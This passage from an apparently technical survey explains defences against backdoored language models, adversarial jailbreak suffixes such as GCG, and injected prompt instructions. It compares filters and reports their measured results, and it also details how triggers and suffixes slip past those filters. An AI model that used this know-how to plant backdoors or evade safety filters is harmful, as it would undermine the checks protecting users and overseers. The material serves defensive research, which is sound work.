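STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues published in 2019, looks for inputs that contain a trigger without trying to locate the trigger itself. It makes several copies of an input, changes each one differently, and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when one answer has most of the probability. Low entropy across the copies is a warning sign because, as *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) explains, a text that contains a trigger should keep getting the same answer whatever happens to the other words.

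MDP, a 2023 defence by Xi, Du and colleagues, uses almost the opposite signal. It masks random words and treats a large change in the output as suspicious, much as UniGuardian later did.

Both can be right about the same backdoor. STRIP benefits from the copies in which the trigger survives, and MDP from those in which it doesn't. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran versions of both with 50 copies, replacing half of the tokens for STRIP and masking 30% for MDP. If each word's fate is roughly independent of the others, these settings imply the following average numbers of copies:

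| Trigger | STRIP: copies where it still works | MDP: copies where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 25 | 15 |
| Three words, all needed | 6 | 33 |
| Three words, any one enough | 44 | 1 |

STRIP should do best on redundant triggers and MDP on conjunctive ones. Of the three claims, STRIP depends on concentration, because a small trigger has a fair chance of surviving when half of the text changes. It doesn't depend on removal, but MDP does. The two filters could also raise false alarms on different honest inputs. STRIP flags an input if the model's answer stays the same when the words change, so it could flag a review that is positive from start to finish. MDP flags an input if the answer changes as much as it would under attack, so it could flag a review whose meaning depends on the word "not".

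*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that adds a word to the text instead of removing any. The defender first prepares a rare word so that inserting it noticeably lowers the model's confidence on clean inputs. At test time, the filter inserts the word and measures the drop. If the confidence hardly changes, a trigger is probably keeping the prediction stable, and the filter rejects the input. The trigger doesn't have to be concentrated in a few tokens, and the filter doesn't have to remove it. The method relies only on a difference in robustness between clean and attacked texts, and it takes just one extra run of the model per input. *RAP* reports better protection than earlier filters on sentiment and toxicity tasks, with much less computation.

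RAP did much worse in later tests. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) tried it on 27 combinations of three classifiers, three attacks and three datasets. Attack success fell below 5% in four of them and stayed at 93% or more in the other 23. This split suggests that the result depends heavily on some detail of the set-up, perhaps the word that RAP inserts. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) inserted "cf". If a model's backdoor responds to "cf", inserting it activates the backdoor in every clean text being tested. Das and colleagues had "cf" among their triggers, but it is unclear whether their version of RAP also inserted it.

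### Using the model's own gradients and attention

A backdoored classifier has learned to base its decision on the trigger, so the usual tools for explaining decisions should identify it. IMBERT, a filter that He and colleagues proposed for BERT and related language models, works in four steps.

1. The model classifies the text as usual.
2. IMBERT treats the predicted label as if it were correct and computes the loss, then the gradient of that loss with respect to each token.
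3. It ranks the tokens by the size of their gradients.
4. It deletes or masks the top *K* tokens, and the model classifies what is left.

One variant ranks tokens by how much attention they receive from the other tokens in the model's last layer. Neither variant needs a second language model, but IMBERT works only if all three claims hold.

IMBERT was very good at finding rare trigger words when it used gradients. When it marked as many words as the attacker had inserted, 94% to 98.5% of the marked words were triggers, depending on the dataset. When it used attention instead, only 36% to 61% were.

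Removing the marked words worked less well. With *K* set to 3 on SST-2, attack success fell from 100% to about 36%, but accuracy on clean reviews also fell by 15 to 17 points. In clean reviews, the filter can remove the words that matter most, such as "tedious" in He and colleagues' example, "a sometimes tedious film". They observed that a backdoored model is extremely confident when the trigger is present, which makes all the gradients small, so they changed IMBERT to remove words only if their gradients were below a cutoff. This reduced the accuracy loss to 1 point, but attack success rose to 60.4%.

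He and colleagues suspect that attacks survive because IMBERT also removes harmless words that would have led to the right answer. Leftover triggers may explain more of the surviving attacks. Their attack inserts one, three or five trigger words into each text, chosen at random, and a model trained on such examples learns to respond to just one. If IMBERT removes three words from a text with five triggers, at least two remain. About a third of the attacked texts would have five triggers, which is close to the 36% of attacks that survived the simpler version. When He and colleagues gave IMBERT the exact number of triggers in each text, attack success dropped to 12.2%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

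The pattern was reversed for the sentence trigger "I watched this movie". IMBERT was worse at finding the trigger's words, with a precision of 73%, but it reduced attack success to 18.9%. Breaking up the sentence is apparently enough to disable the trigger, even if IMBERT misses some of the words.

Li and colleagues' AttDef takes a similar approach but first uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that someone has swapped into a text, to check whether any word looks out of place. If none does, the text goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, AttDef traces the classifier's decision back through its layers to give each word an attribution score, masks the words that score above a threshold, and runs the classifier again.

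The gate is meant to protect clean inputs. On SST-2, it reduced the loss in clean accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.8. But ELECTRA flagged 24% of clean texts in SST-2, 74% in a set of tweets and 93% in the long IMDb reviews, so the gate was nearly always open for long texts.

Averaged over four datasets, AttDef cut attack success by 48 points and ONION by 44, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.7 and 1.6 points respectively. The results varied widely by dataset. On IMDb, AttDef cut attack success by 51 points and ONION by 0.14, but on the tweets AttDef cut it by 24 points and ONION by 64. Li and colleagues had put three trigger words into each tweet. With only one, AttDef's reduction rose to 61 points, probably because each trigger gets a lower score when several contribute to a decision. ONION is less affected by this because it scores each word's fluency separately.

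AttDef did much better when the defender could also inspect the poisoned training data. Li and colleagues ran the same attribution on every training text, collected the words that kept scoring highly, and masked those words in all later inputs. The average reduction in attack success rose to 80 points, while clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Trigger words are easier to identify across thousands of sentences than in one. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't do this, because the training data don't come with it.

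### Multiplying gradients by attention

In 2025, Das and colleagues combined attention and gradients, the two signals that IMBERT had used separately. Their filter, X-GRAAD, adds up the attention each token receives across all of a model's layers and subtracts the average for that text. It then multiplies the result by the size of the token's gradient relative to the average gradient. A token scores highly only if both its attention and its gradient are high, and the text's score is that of its highest-scoring token.

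If that score exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD misspells the suspicious word by inserting or replacing one or two characters, rather than deleting it. For example, "cf" might become "cxf", which no longer triggers the backdoor. A harmless word is meant to stay readable when misspelled this way. The threshold normally leaves 95% of clean validation texts unchanged.

On BERT, the filter reduced attack success to 0% on SST-2, IMDb and a news-topic dataset for all three attacks tested. Clean accuracy on SST-2 ranged from 90.7% to 93.0%, within about 2 points of the accuracy under ONION. Rates of exactly zero are a little surprising, because the model gets 7% to 9% of clean SST-2 reviews wrong. Even with every trigger removed, it should label some positive reviews negative, which counts as a success for the attacker. Das and colleagues observe in another experiment that the misspellings can push attacked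 texts towards the correct class, and something similar may be happening here.

X-GRAAD worked less well on other models. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, gives less distinct scores, so Das and colleagues lowered the threshold until the filter flagged about 35% of clean texts. Against one attack on SST-2, clean accuracy was then 81.5%, compared with 92.4% under ONION, and 20% of attacks still worked. On DeBERTa, a larger model, one attack on news topic classification succeeded 48.5% of the time after X-GRAAD and 3.9% after ONION.

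These tests also show that ONION's results depend so much on the set-up that a single figure for how well it works would mean little. With rare-word triggers in SST-2 reviews and BERT as the victim, Das and colleagues found that 14% of attacks survived ONION, while Li and colleagues found about 29% and He and colleagues 72%. On IMDb, Li and colleagues found almost no effect, but Das and colleagues measured survival rates of 14% to 19%. Different thresholds and different numbers of inserted words probably account for much of this variation.

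Das and colleagues also tried three-word and two-word triggers, such as "a crimson echo" and "james bond". The trained models had mostly attached the backdoor to one word of the phrase ("crimson" and "bond" in these cases), and misspelling that word cut attack success from 100% to 5.8% and from 83% to 2.2%. This helps word-level filters, because a trigger that looks spread out may be concentrated in one word inside the model. But in the larger language model that Sivapiromrat and colleagues poisoned, "James" and "Bond" had nearly equal effects. Nothing in either experiment forced the model to respond only to the whole phrase, so each could learn any shortcut that worked.

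### Influence and independence

Filters based on influence often have trouble with words like "tedious" and "not", which are influential for good reasons. UNMASK, which Wang and colleagues introduced in November 2026, addresses this by looking for a token that strongly affects the answer but has little connection to the words around it.

UNMASK works on masked diffusion language models. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in several positions at a time, while most chatbots write from left to right. They can also predict a blanked-out word anywhere in the prompt from the words on both sides, and UNMASK uses these predictions to measure how well each word fits.

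For each token in the prompt, it calculates two numbers. To get the influence, UNMASK masks the token and compares the model's first predictions for every position in the answer with those for the full prompt. The comparison uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The influence is the average over the five positions that change most. The other number is

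independence = *m* / (*m* + *c*),

where *c* is the probability the model gives the token when it can read the rest of the prompt, and *m* is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. If the context makes the token more likely, *c* is larger than *m* and the independence is below one half. UNMASK multiplies the two numbers, and the highest product in the prompt decides whether to raise an alarm.

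As an illustration, if "not" in "The plot is not good" has a *c* of 0.2 and an *m* of 0.005, its independence is about 0.02. A stray "sudo" at the start of a cooking question might have a *c* of 0.00002 and an *m* of 0.0001, which gives an independence of about 0.83. If both words have an influence of 3, their final scores are about 0.07 and 2.5, so "not" no longer looks like a trigger even though it affects the answer as much as "sudo" does.

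Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models, built with two attacks on four diffusion models. The triggers were "sudo" at the start of the prompt or rare items such as "kerfuffle" at any position. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean prompts, UNMASK caught 99.3% of the attacked ones, and the best of seven older methods caught 54.8%. The auROC scores cover twelve groups of these models:

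| Method | Lowest auROC | Highest auROC |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.253 | 0.551 |
| MDP | 0.484 | 0.909 |
| IMBERT (gradients) | 0.390 | 0.892 |
| ONION | 0.607 | 0.908 |
| UNMASK | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The older methods were at a disadvantage because they were designed for other kinds of model, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them. STRIP's scores, mostly below 0.5, are probably due more to the adaptation than to the underlying idea.

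With its threshold set on 50 clean prompts, UNMASK flagged only 5.2% to 7.6% of other clean prompts on unpoisoned models. Each check took 0.09 to 0.95 seconds, and generating a full answer took at least five times as long when the model handled one prompt at a time.

Most of the filter's accuracy seems to come from independence. Wang and colleagues tested the two numbers separately in eight groups, and independence had the higher auROC in all eight, never below 0.95. Influence alone was no better than guessing in one group. But combining them still helped. On one model, influence alone caught 46% of attacks and independence alone caught 66%, while their product caught 99%.

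This means UNMASK derives partly from ONION, so it would probably share ONION's difficulty in detecting triggers that fit their context. Wang and colleagues tested it on common words, including "given", which appears in 23% of ordinary coding instructions, and it caught every attack. However, they put the word at the front of the prompt, where it may not have fitted the sentence that followed. A common word in a natural position would be a harder test. Longer triggers were somewhat harder to catch. Across twelve backdoors with phrases of two or three tokens, detection was perfect for eight and fell to 61% for the worst.

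These tests did not include redundant triggers, which could lower both numbers. If "sudo" appeared twice, masking one copy would have less influence, and the visible copy would make the masked one easier to guess, which would raise *c*. The influence might still be measurable, as it was when UniGuardian was tested on a similar trigger, but the effect on the independence score is a problem that UniGuardian doesn't have.

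An attacker who knows about UNMASK could also train the backdoor to change the model's first predictions as little as possible. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the trigger influenced those predictions less, but the attack's success rate also fell from 82% to 6%.

A defender who finds the exact trigger can use it to repair the model as well as block the prompt. Wang and colleagues inserted the detected trigger into 512 harmless prompts and trained the model to answer as if the trigger weren't there. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while average answer quality barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale. STRIP and RAP don't allow this repair because they flag an input without identifying the trigger.

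### A trigger with no spaces

These filters can also fail because of how they split text into words, regardless of how an attack's influence is distributed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, tested ONION against a backdoor that makes a model reveal secrets from its training data. ONION splits text at spaces and punctuation. The attackers wrote their trigger query as one unbroken string, so ONION counted it as a single word. Deleting that word left no text whose perplexity ONION could compare with the original's, so it passed the query on unchanged. The attack kept a success rate of 99.89%.

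This is an implementation flaw. The language model still splits the query into many tokens, and a filter could score those instead of the text between spaces. It could also measure the perplexity of the whole query, which is likely to be very high, and reject the query. Deleting a few pieces might not be the right response, because the query contains no legitimate request to preserve.

It helps to classify failures by whether a better version of the same filter would fix them. ONION's trouble with long reviews looks fixable, because a filter could add up the improbability of the words instead of averaging it, so an odd word would count as much in a long text as in a short one. The experiment with the exact trigger count showed that IMBERT's fixed limit of three words is also an implementation fault.

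ONION fails on "I watched this movie" for a different reason. The problem is the signal it uses, since no threshold or word splitter will make a fluent sentence look odd. But the trigger is still a few neighbouring words, and IMBERT, which uses another signal, stopped most of those attacks. The localization assumption itself is at fault only when there is no small group of words for any signal to find, as when a backdoor responds to an input's length or grammar, or to the first letters of twelve words.

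An attack's success rate alone doesn't show why a filter failed. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that on one dataset, after ONION filtering, one attack succeeded between 1.60% and 50.20% of the time, depending on the model, while three other attacks succeeded at least 97.80% of the time. A 99% success rate can come from a trigger that no word filter could isolate or from one that a filter would expose if it split words differently.

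## Erasing and perturbing prompts to catch jailbreaks

Jailbreaks work on models that no one has tampered with, unlike the attacks that trigger-word filters guard against. In 2023, machine-optimized suffixes made jailbreaks easy to mass-produce. They were found with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a search method that uses a model's gradients to keep swapping tokens in a suffix until the model starts to comply. A typical GCG suffix is about 20 tokens long, reads as nonsense, and stops working if a few of its characters change. Each of these weaknesses led to a defence. An attack can have one weakness without the others, so it matters whether a defence requires the attack to be short or only requires it to break when a few characters change.

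### Erasing tokens until the request is bare

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, present a procedure called erase-and-check, which relies on the adversarial text being short. It uses a safety filter, which can be any program that labels text harmful or safe. In suffix mode, the procedure has three steps.

1. The filter reads the whole prompt.
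2. The procedure deletes the last token and the filter reads the rest. It then does the same with the last two tokens deleted, and so on up to a chosen maximum of *d*.
3. If the filter flags any of these texts, the procedure rejects the prompt.

In the example of the chatbot that must not give away the endings of detective novels, an attacker sends "Tell me who the murderer is" followed by three nonsense words that get the request past the filter. If each word counts as one token, three deletions leave only "Tell me who the murderer is", which the filter should catch.

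To derive the certificate, let *P* be the harmful request alone, and suppose the attacker adds a suffix of *l* tokens, where *l* is at most *d*.

1. One of the texts that the procedure checks is the attacked prompt with its last *l* tokens deleted.
2. That text is exactly *P*.
3. If the filter flags *P*, the procedure therefore rejects the attacked prompt.

If the filter is random, the same argument shows that the chance of rejecting the attacked prompt is at least the chance that the filter flags *P*. The proof doesn't depend on what the suffix contains or require the attack to be brittle, so the guarantee also covers suffixes that nobody has invented yet, including fluent ones.

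Finding the certified detection rate only requires running the filter on bare harmful requests. Llama 2, prompted to classify each request as harmful or not, detected 92% of the 520 in AdvBench, a standard set. Kumar and colleagues also trained a small classifier based on DistilBERT, which detected all 120 harmful requests held back for testing. For comparison, they cite earlier results in which a 20-token suffix cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to as little as 16%.

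The guarantee depends on rejecting a prompt after a single flag. Kumar and colleagues show that if the procedure required flags on a majority of the texts, it could certify only suffixes no longer than half of *d*. They can use the stricter single-flag rule because an attacker has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

### The price of scattered tokens

Insertion mode allows the attacker's tokens to form one unbroken block anywhere in the prompt, and infusion mode allows them to be scattered. The proof barely changes, because one of the deletions still removes exactly the attacker's tokens. The number of deletions changes enormously. For a 100-token prompt, the counts are:

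| Mode | Texts to check if *d* is 3 | Texts to check if *d* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 3 | 20 |
| Insertion | 297 | 1,810 |
| Infusion | 166,750 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

The 166,750 combinations are 100 single tokens, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 trios. Infusion mode checks every trio, so it handles redundant triggers that UniGuardian's random masks would rarely hide completely, but it does this by brute force. On prompts averaging only about 14 tokens, it took 0.32 seconds per prompt with the fast DistilBERT filter for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way, and included the mode to show that the method could be extended.

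More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. The question "How do I kill a Python process" is harmless, but deleting the last three words leaves "How do I kill", which looks dangerous. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 20 checks would reject about 2% of harmless prompts and 1,810 checks would reject about 84%.

Real errors are not independent, and the measured rates were much better. In suffix mode with *d* set to 20, erase-and-check accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. The test was rather easy, though. ChatGPT had written the safe prompts, on subjects such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie, and they were so short that many deletions left only a fragment or nothing. Llama 2 had instructions to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short or unclear, and DistilBERT had been trained on truncated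 safe prompts. Long prompts from real users would be a better test of false alarms. The acceptance rates matter as much as the certificate, since a filter that flagged everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%.

Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that have no guarantees. They attacked the DistilBERT filter with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, optimized to fool it. One version checks a random 30% of the shortened texts and caught more than 90% of the attacks. Another repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most raises the filter's "harmful" score. After nine rounds, it caught over 94% of the attacks while flagging fewer than 4% of safe prompts.

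These results are better than we would expect from the certificate alone. With a 20-token suffix and *d* at 20, only one of the shortened texts is free of the suffix, and a 30% sample would usually miss it. Nine deletions can't remove all 20 tokens either. The filter must often have detected the request with part of the suffix still attached, so these suffixes were short and also tended to stop working when only some of their tokens were deleted.

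### Voting over damaged copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that relies only on the brittleness of adversarial suffixes. Without a defence, the GCG attack, which adds such a suffix to a prompt, succeeded 98% of the time on the chatbot Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters in the suffix could bring success below 1%. SmoothLLM exploits this brittleness without knowing whether a prompt has a suffix or where it is.

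1. It makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share *q* of the characters in each. It can swap characters for random ones, insert new ones, or overwrite one continuous patch.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases or another model, labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers that agree with it.

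The analysis assumes that a suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least *k* of the suffix's characters have changed and succeeds otherwise. Suppose the prompt has *m* characters, *s* of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM swaps *M* characters in each copy for random ones from an alphabet of *v*. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the chance that one copy defeats the attack is

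α = Σ [ C(*s*, *i*) C(*m* − *s*, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*) ] × β(*i*),

where *i* runs from *k* to the smaller of *M* and *s*. The bracket is the chance that exactly *i* of the chosen positions fall in the suffix. The factor β(*i*) is the chance that at least *k* of those *i* characters really change, since a random replacement matches the old character one time in *v*:

β(*i*) = Σ C(*i*, *j*) ((*v* − 1)/*v*)ʲ (1/*v*)ⁱ⁻ʲ, for *j* from *k* to *i*.

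The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies defeat the attack, which has probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*.

As a small example, take a ten-character prompt whose last five characters are the suffix. SmoothLLM changes two characters in each of five copies, the alphabet has 100 characters, and one change is enough to break the attack. Of the 45 possible pairs of positions, 10 miss the suffix, 25 hit it once and 10 hit it twice. So α is (25/45) × 0.99 + (10/45) × 0.9999, or 0.77, and the vote raises the defence's chance of success to 0.92. (The formula printed in the *SmoothLLM* paper has C(*M*, *i*) in place of C(*s*, *i*), which would give an α of only 0.24. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, print the correct count.)

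If breaking the attack takes two changes instead of one, α drops to 0.22 and the vote lowers the defense's chance of success further, to 0.07. Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely, so extra copies help only if a single copy usually defeats the attack.

SmoothLLM's formula doesn't require the attack to sit in a compact suffix, although Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) describe the defence that way in *Breaking the Assumptions*. If all ten characters in the example belonged to the attack, both changes would certainly land on it. Even an attack that took two changes to break would then fail in 98% of copies, compared with 22% when it filled only half of the prompt. For a given *k*, a longer payload is easier to hit. SmoothLLM fails against an attack of any length that survives more changes than the defence makes.

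The share of characters changed therefore matters a lot. Robey and colleagues' prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. If an attack takes eight changes to the suffix to break, changing 10% of the characters in each of ten copies gives the defence a 99% chance of success. Changing 5% gives it almost no chance, because that is only eight characters per copy and all of them would have to fall in the suffix. In practice, SmoothLLM did much better at 5%, which suggests that real GCG suffixes usually break after fewer than eight changes.

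### The results on machine-optimized suffixes

SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2 when it used character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt. Two copies were enough to reduce it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. In the paper's June 2024 revision, Robey and colleagues compared several defences on another set of prompts and averaged GCG's success over Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average was 23.75% without a defence, 3.75% when software removed non-dictionary words, 0.75% with SmoothLLM, and 0.5% with a perplexity filter.

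These figures and the erase-and-check certificate are the best argument for defending against jailbreaks by removing or altering part of the prompt. Several unrelated methods nearly eliminated the leading automated attack of 2023 without retraining the model. Defending was also much faster than attacking, as SmoothLLM took about four seconds per prompt with ten copies, while GCG took 90 minutes or more to find a suffix. Attacks that Robey and colleagues optimized against a simplified stand-in for SmoothLLM did no better than ordinary ones. The results were weaker for PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes fluent rewordings. Its average success rate fell from 53% to about 21%.

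This protection gives ordinary users worse answers. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, SmoothLLM with 20 copies and 5% patches lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%, and swaps lowered it to 64.3%. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell from 33.8% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four answers, although Robey and colleagues describe the scores on this test and on ToxiGen as particularly close to the undefended ones. On ToxiGen, a yes-or-no task, the undefended models scored barely above 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

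The paper suggests avoiding this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As written, this rule would let most GCG attacks through, because damaged copies of an attacked prompt usually don't jailbreak the model. The good results reported for this variant presumably come from a somewhat different rule.

Real suffixes don't fit the definition of *k*-instability exactly. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell gradually as more characters changed, roughly following 0.292*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013. On this curve, the success rate takes six changes to fall below 5% and never drops below about 1.3%. They replace the strict assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after *k* or more changes. This multiplies their lower bound on α by 1 − ε.

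This is more realistic, but they estimate ε by averaging over many attacks, whereas each vote is on a single attack. If every suffix had a 5% chance of surviving in each copy, a vote over ten copies would almost always block it. If instead 5% of suffixes survived nearly all changes, the average would be the same, but the vote would fail to block any of those suffixes. An attacker who tests suffixes before using them would keep the ones that survive.

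### Rejecting unlikely text

Perplexity filters rely on GCG suffixes looking like nonsense, and don't delete anything or test how the model reacts. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* describes a filter that rejects a prompt if its log perplexity exceeds a threshold, and a windowed version that scores one stretch of text at a time. Robey and colleagues followed that paper in setting the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests, so that the filter catches the suffix and leaves the request to the model's safety training.

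Scoring a prompt in windows helps because averaging over a long prompt can hide a short suffix, the same problem ONION had with long reviews. Suppose a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000 and the rest of the prompt has a perplexity of 20. If the rest is also 20 tokens long, the whole prompt scores 316. If the rest is 200 tokens long, the whole prompt scores 33, which looks ordinary, but a window over the suffix still scores 5,000. The whole-prompt filter therefore works only when strange text makes up enough of the prompt, but the windowed filter can catch a smaller share if it is concentrated in one place.

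Pratap and colleagues report that another 2023 study, by Alon and Kamfonas, found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. To reduce false alarms, the study added a small classifier that considers the prompt's length as well as its perplexity. Attackers can also adjust to the filter. When *Baseline Defenses* modified GCG to search for suffixes with low perplexity as well as high success, nearly all the attacks got past the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one.

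*Baseline Defenses* called perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed". One reason, given in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), is that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity too. However, the method adds almost no computation, because a model already calculates the necessary token probabilities as it reads the prompt.

### Weakening, discarding and rewriting tokens

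Newer defences try to keep the prompt usable instead of rejecting it. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, start from the observation that jailbroken models often begin by agreeing to help. They calculate an "affirmation loss", which is

−log *p*("Sure, I'd like to help you with this." given the prompt),

and measure how sensitive it is to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. A token's influence is the size of this gradient. Token Highlighter picks the most influential 25% of tokens, multiplies their embeddings by 0.3 for Vicuna or 0.5 for Llama 2, and lets the model answer. Hu and colleagues call this soft removal, and chose it because deleting tokens outright does more harm to ordinary answers. It needs only one extra forward and backward pass through the model.

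The method weakens a quarter of the prompt's tokens, so the payload need not be very compact. But the payload's influence must fall mostly on the chosen tokens, and the attack must fail when they are weakened. The method also has no threshold for suspicion, so it weakens a quarter of the tokens in even harmless prompts. One possible weakness is that the size of a gradient doesn't reveal its direction. A word that makes the model more likely to refuse can be as influential as one that makes it more likely to comply, and weakening the first kind would help the attacker.

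IBProtector, a defence from 2024, uses a small additional model trained to choose which tokens of the prompt to keep. The resulting mask should pass on as little of the prompt as possible, but enough for the protected model to refuse harmful requests and answer others normally. The "IB" stands for information bottleneck, the name for this trade-off in information theory. IBProtector can discard a payload even if it is long or scattered, but the request must still be recognizable after the mask removes the persuasive part.

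Self-denoised smoothing masks a random share of the prompt's words and has the same model fill the gaps. It repeats this to get several rewritten copies, then takes a vote over their results, as SmoothLLM does. The rewriting should make the damaged text readable again, which addresses SmoothLLM's main drawback. Like SmoothLLM, the method relies on the attack being fragile and doesn't require locating it. A nonsense suffix is hard to reconstruct from its remaining words, but the model might restore a fluent one almost unchanged.

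### What the certificates cover

| Defence | Needs a compact payload | Needs a fragile attack | Certificate for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Yes (few tokens, which infusion mode allows to be scattered) | No | Any added text within the limit *d* |
| SmoothLLM | No | Yes | Suffixes with a given *k* |
| Perplexity filter | Only if windowed | No | None |
| Token Highlighter | Partly | Yes | None |
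| IBProtector | No | Only when the mask removes the payload | None |
| Self-denoised smoothing | No | Yes | None |

Erase-and-check has a stronger certificate against jailbreaks than SmoothLLM. It covers every suffix of up to *d* tokens, so an attacker gains nothing by searching for a better suffix of the same length. SmoothLLM's certificate covers only suffixes that stop working after *k* changes, and an attacker can search for one of the same length that survives more changes. Its guarantee is also probabilistic, because SmoothLLM changes the prompt at random.

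The 92% guarantee for erase-and-check covers only the filter's verdict on the prompt, not the chatbot's answer. It assumes that the bare request survives word for word inside the attacked prompt, and that the filter would recognize it. AdvBench requests are blunt, so the 92% might not hold for subtler ones. If an attacker rewords the request, or wraps it in a story longer than *d* tokens, no deletion restores the original and the certificate doesn't apply. In the detective example, asking the chatbot to play a librarian writing a catalogue entry has this effect.

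Self-denoised smoothing has a certificate, but Pratap and colleagues point out that it covers a different task, the classification of film reviews and news articles when an attacker replaces a limited number of words. The basic argument is that if a random mask hides every replaced word, the masked copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore change the classifier's vote only on copies in which a replaced word stays visible.

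Suppose each copy of a 20-word text keeps four words and masks the other 16. An attacker who replaces one word can affect at most 20% of the copies, so a correct answer that had more than 70% of the votes still has a majority. If the attacker replaces two words, the correct answer needs to have had about 87% of the votes. With three, the attacker can affect 51% of the copies, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. If each copy kept 14 words instead, a single replaced word would appear in 70% of them, and we couldn't use this argument to certify any answer.

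*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies this kind of guarantee to jailbreaks, counting how many token edits a safety verdict can withstand. The same trade-off applies. Keeping fewer tokens makes a copy more likely to contain none of the attacker's edits, but it also leaves the classifier less text to judge. If a request's harm lies in how its sentences fit together, the classifier may not recognize it from the few words that remain.

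## Finding injected instructions in text the model reads

Locating the malicious tokens is more useful against prompt injections than against jailbreaks. A prompt injection usually comes from someone other than the user, so deleting it leaves the user's task intact. Cutting words out of a jailbreak can destroy the request along with the attack, because the same person wrote both. Locating an injection can also help identify the attacker. For example, a shop that finds an injected instruction among its product reviews can look up who posted it.

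UniGuardian, which hides a few words at a time, did worse on injected instructions than on backdoors. Newer defences mostly remove or test whole passages.

### Separating the attacker's text from the rest

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that a defender runs after a detector has flagged a text. The method treats an injected prompt as an instruction and the data it applies to, such as a question and the sentences the question is about, and looks for each separately.

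1. It splits each sentence into segments by comparing the embeddings of neighbouring words. If their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, is below zero, a new segment begins.
2. It searches for the shortest opening stretch of the text that a detector flags, marks the last segment of that stretch as contaminated, and sets it aside. It repeats this until the detector accepts what is left.
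3. It checks the segments that follow each marked instruction for injected data, which the detector tends to miss.

Deleting everything marked gives the recovered text, which the model can use for the original task.

The detector is a modified version of DataSentinel, a small language model that is told to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If it fails to repeat the key, something in the text probably diverted it. Jia and colleagues also trained their version on fragments, because the original was trained to judge whole documents.

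Suppose a CV has eight segments and the hidden instruction only becomes recognizable in the fifth. The detector accepts segments 1 to 4, flags 1 to 6, then flags 1 to 5, so it finds the fifth in three checks. Checking the segments together also helps when the first step has cut an instruction in half.

For the third step, let *A* be the user's task and the clean text so far, *D* the segments that might be injected data, and *R* the segments after them. GPT-2 calculates

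score = log *p*(*R* given *A*) − log *p*(*R* given *A* and *D*).

The score is positive if *D* makes the following text harder to predict, as an unrelated passage might. PromptLocate removes the shortest *D* with a positive score, provided the detector accepts the text without it. If no *D* qualifies, it removes the whole stretch, which may include legitimate text.

### Comparison with attribution

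Jia and colleagues compared PromptLocate with three attribution methods on seven attacks and 49 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's. Single-feature attribution keeps one segment and hides the rest, feature-removal attribution leaves out one segment at a time, and the third method uses Shapley values. Each method marked either only its top segment or every segment above a threshold. The figures measure how closely the marked words matched the true injection, where 1 is a perfect match.

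| Method | Top segment only | All segments above a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 0.22 to 0.74 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| Feature-removal | 0.28 to 0.73 | 0.25 to 0.76 |
| Shapley | 0.21 to 0.74 | 0.23 to 0.78 |

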